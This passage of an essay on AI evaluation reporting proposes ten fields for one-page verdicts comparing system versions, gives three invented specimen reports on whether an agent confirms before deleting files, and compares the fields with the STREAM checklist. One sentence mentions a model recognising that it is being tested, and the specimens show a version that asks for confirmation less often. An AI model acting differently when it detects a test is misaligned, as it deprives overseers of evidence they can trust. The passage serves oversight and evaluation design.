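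- *Reference*: what the evaluator compared the system with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models on six tests. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found the model ahead on three tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.
- *System version*: the model, its tools and its safeguards. A name in a settings file isn't enough. Ning and colleagues' software requested some models under the name of a Claude model, and the provider supplied DeepSeek models. They knew this and checked the identity in each reply, but for one model the provider gave no revision number at all.
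- *Tests scheduled and completed*: both numbers, plus any restarts. An evaluator who can quietly restart a bad run can keep going until B passes. Ning and colleagues keep every attempt in the record once it has started, including timeouts.
- *Margin*: how large a difference still counts as a match, and when the evaluator chose it. Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can choose the verdict.
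- *Verdict*: one of the agreed words, with the interval behind it, so that a reader who needs a stricter margin can apply it.
- *Cause of any missing evidence*: what is missing, why, and who could supply it. Bousetouane's format has a fixed list of causes, which separates a test that nobody wrote from one that nobody selected or one whose conditions never arose. Each has a different remedy, and a fixed list leaves no room for "technical reasons".
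- *Conclusions the result does not support*: the two or three mistakes readers are most likely to make. Bousetouane uses a catalogue of 48 standard limitations, which software can check, but people tend to skip standard warnings.
- *Expiry*: the changes that end the verdict, and a final date. Rao and colleagues list the right frequency of monitoring as an open question, so any date is partly a guess. The list of changes matters more.
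- *Default action*: what happens if nobody makes a decision. The company chooses this before testing, and the evaluator prints it next to the verdict so that nobody has to look it up.

### Three specimen reports

The following reports are illustrations. The systems, dates and results are invented.

> *Illustration 1: match*
>
> - Claim: in the standard deletion tests, version B asks for confirmation about as often as version A.
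> - Reference: version A, which asked in 1,800 of 2,000 tests (90%).
> - System version: B, build 412, with file and terminal tools and the usual instructions.
> - Tests: 2,000 scheduled, 2,000 completed, 14 restarted after a server crash.
> - Margin: five percentage points either way, chosen on 2 November, before testing.
> - Verdict: match. B asked in 1,760 tests (88%), an estimated fall of 0.4 to 3.6 points.
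> - Missing evidence: none.
> - Does not show: that B deletes the right files, or that A asked often enough.
> - Expires: on any change to the model, tools or instructions, and on 1 March at the latest.
> - Default action: B gets the same permissions as A.

> *Illustration 2: drift*
>
> - Claim: in the standard deletion tests, version B asks for confirmation about as often as version A.
> - Reference: version A, which asked in 180 of 200 tests (90%).
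> - System version: B, build 431, with file and terminal tools and the usual instructions.
> - Tests: 200 scheduled, 194 completed, none restarted.
> - Margin: five percentage points either way, chosen on 2 November, before testing.
> - Verdict: drift. B asked in 150 of 194 tests (77%), an estimated fall of 6.6 to 18.7 points.
> - Missing evidence: six tests ran out of time in very large folders. If B had asked in all six, the estimated fall would be 6.1 to 17.9 points, and the verdict would be the same.
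> - Does not show: why B changed, or that B is more dangerous than A in other ways.
> - Expires: when a new build replaces build 431.
> - Default action: the company keeps using A.

> *Illustration 3: unverifiable*
>
> - Claim: in the standard deletion tests, version B asks for confirmation about as often as version A.
> - Reference: version A, which asked in 1,800 of 2,000 tests (90%).
> - System version: B, build 440, with file and terminal tools and the usual instructions.
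> - Tests: 2,000 scheduled, 2,000 run, none with a usable record.
> - Margin: five percentage points either way, chosen on 2 November, before testing.
> - Verdict: unverifiable.
> - Missing evidence: the logs omit B's questions. The company's infrastructure team can record them by changing one setting. More tests would not help until that setting is changed.
> - Does not show: that B asks as often as A, or that it asks less often.
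> - Expires: when an evaluator has compared the versions using complete logs.
> - Default action: B may read and write files but not delete them.

The third report has no expiry date. If it had one, B might regain permission to delete files just because time had passed, and the company would have less reason to fix the logs.

### How the fields compare with STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of what AI models can do with chemistry and biology. They wrote the criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

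| Field | Nearest STREAM criterion |
|---|---|
| Claim | The capability a test measures and the threat it relates to |
| Reference | Human scores or another comparison |
| System version | The exact version and the safeguards active during testing |
| Tests scheduled and completed | The number of questions and runs |
| Margin | The scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether the evaluator set them beforehand |
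| Verdict | Overall conclusions and the evidence for them |
| Cause of missing evidence | None |
| Conclusions not supported | Major limitations, and what would falsify the conclusions |
| Expiry | None, though it asks for predictions of near-term performance |
| Default action | None, though it asks how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release |

A STREAM report and a one-page verdict differ mostly because they have different purposes. A STREAM report helps an expert judge how good the evidence is, so it includes a sample question, the grading method and a description of how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. A manager reads a one-page verdict to learn what to do, and the STREAM material could be an appendix to it. Any notable disagreement about what the results mean is a STREAM item that probably belongs on the first page as well.

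STREAM's example answers show how a report can explain a test's limits when it sets a cutoff. In one, a score below 60% on a laboratory test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, while a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has the skill, and further tests are needed. Readers learn before they see the result that no score on that test could establish that the model is dangerous.

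STREAM also lets developers leave out hazardous details if they confirm that an independent body has seen those details and the body provides a statement. Verdict reports could use the same rule, provided the missing-evidence field separates withheld evidence from evidence that doesn't exist.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that applied. None gave a sample question, full details of how testers prompted the model, or concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. The last omission is the most serious for a verdict, because readers can't tell whether the developer could have reached a different one. All three reports came out before STREAM, so later ones may be better.

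McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet every STREAM criterion even if the underlying test is badly flawed, and that nobody should use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. The same goes for the ten fields, because an evaluator could fill in all of them perfectly for a test that B recognised as a test.

### Will readers take "match" to mean "safe"?

Some readers will probably take "match" to mean that the system is safe, because the word is short and positive and a release often follows it. Careful wording does little to prevent this kind of misreading. Doctors recorded lung scans as negative even when the report called them indeterminate.

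Software can keep some words out of a report, as Bousetouane's checking tool does by rejecting any summary of a legal or industry control that uses the word "compliant". But Ning and colleagues' software stores a pass as "certified", while a separate field records that nobody has issued a formal certificate. Someone who copies only the first value will wrongly think that a certificate exists.

Evaluators can make a "match" verdict harder to mistake for "B is safe" by always stating what matched and how closely, as in "B matches A on asking before deletion, within five points". Somebody will shorten the report, so the evaluator should provide that sentence for people to copy. "Unverifiable" sounds permanent, so the report should give the cause straight after it, as in "unverifiable until the logs record B's questions".

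Researchers could test this wording by extending the experiment suggested earlier for "unverifiable". They would randomly assign each engineer a case file on version B with one of five labels at the top: "safe", "passed", "match", the full sentence, or no label. In half the case files, B would ask as often as A but sometimes delete the wrong files, and the evidence would be in a log at the back. Each engineer would approve B, restrict it, reject it or ask for more evidence, and then say whether the evaluator had shown that B deletes the right files. A "yes" would mean the engineer had inferred more from the verdict than it supported.

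Readers should gain money for good decisions and lose it for bad ones, because otherwise they may be more or less careful than they are at work. If half of those who see "safe" approve the faulty version, the researchers need about 390 readers per label for the file on that version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in approvals. Showing that "match" and "safe" have the same effect to within ten points would take about 430 per label. The file on the sound version would need the same number of readers. Because this requires many engineers, a first trial could use only "safe", "match" and no label.

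A second stage would have some readers summarise the report in one sentence for a colleague, who would decide from the summary alone. Many managers will receive the verdict this way, and "match" seems most likely to become "safe" in such a summary. If readers approve the faulty version as often after "match" as after "safe", evaluators should drop the one-word label and print only the full sentence.
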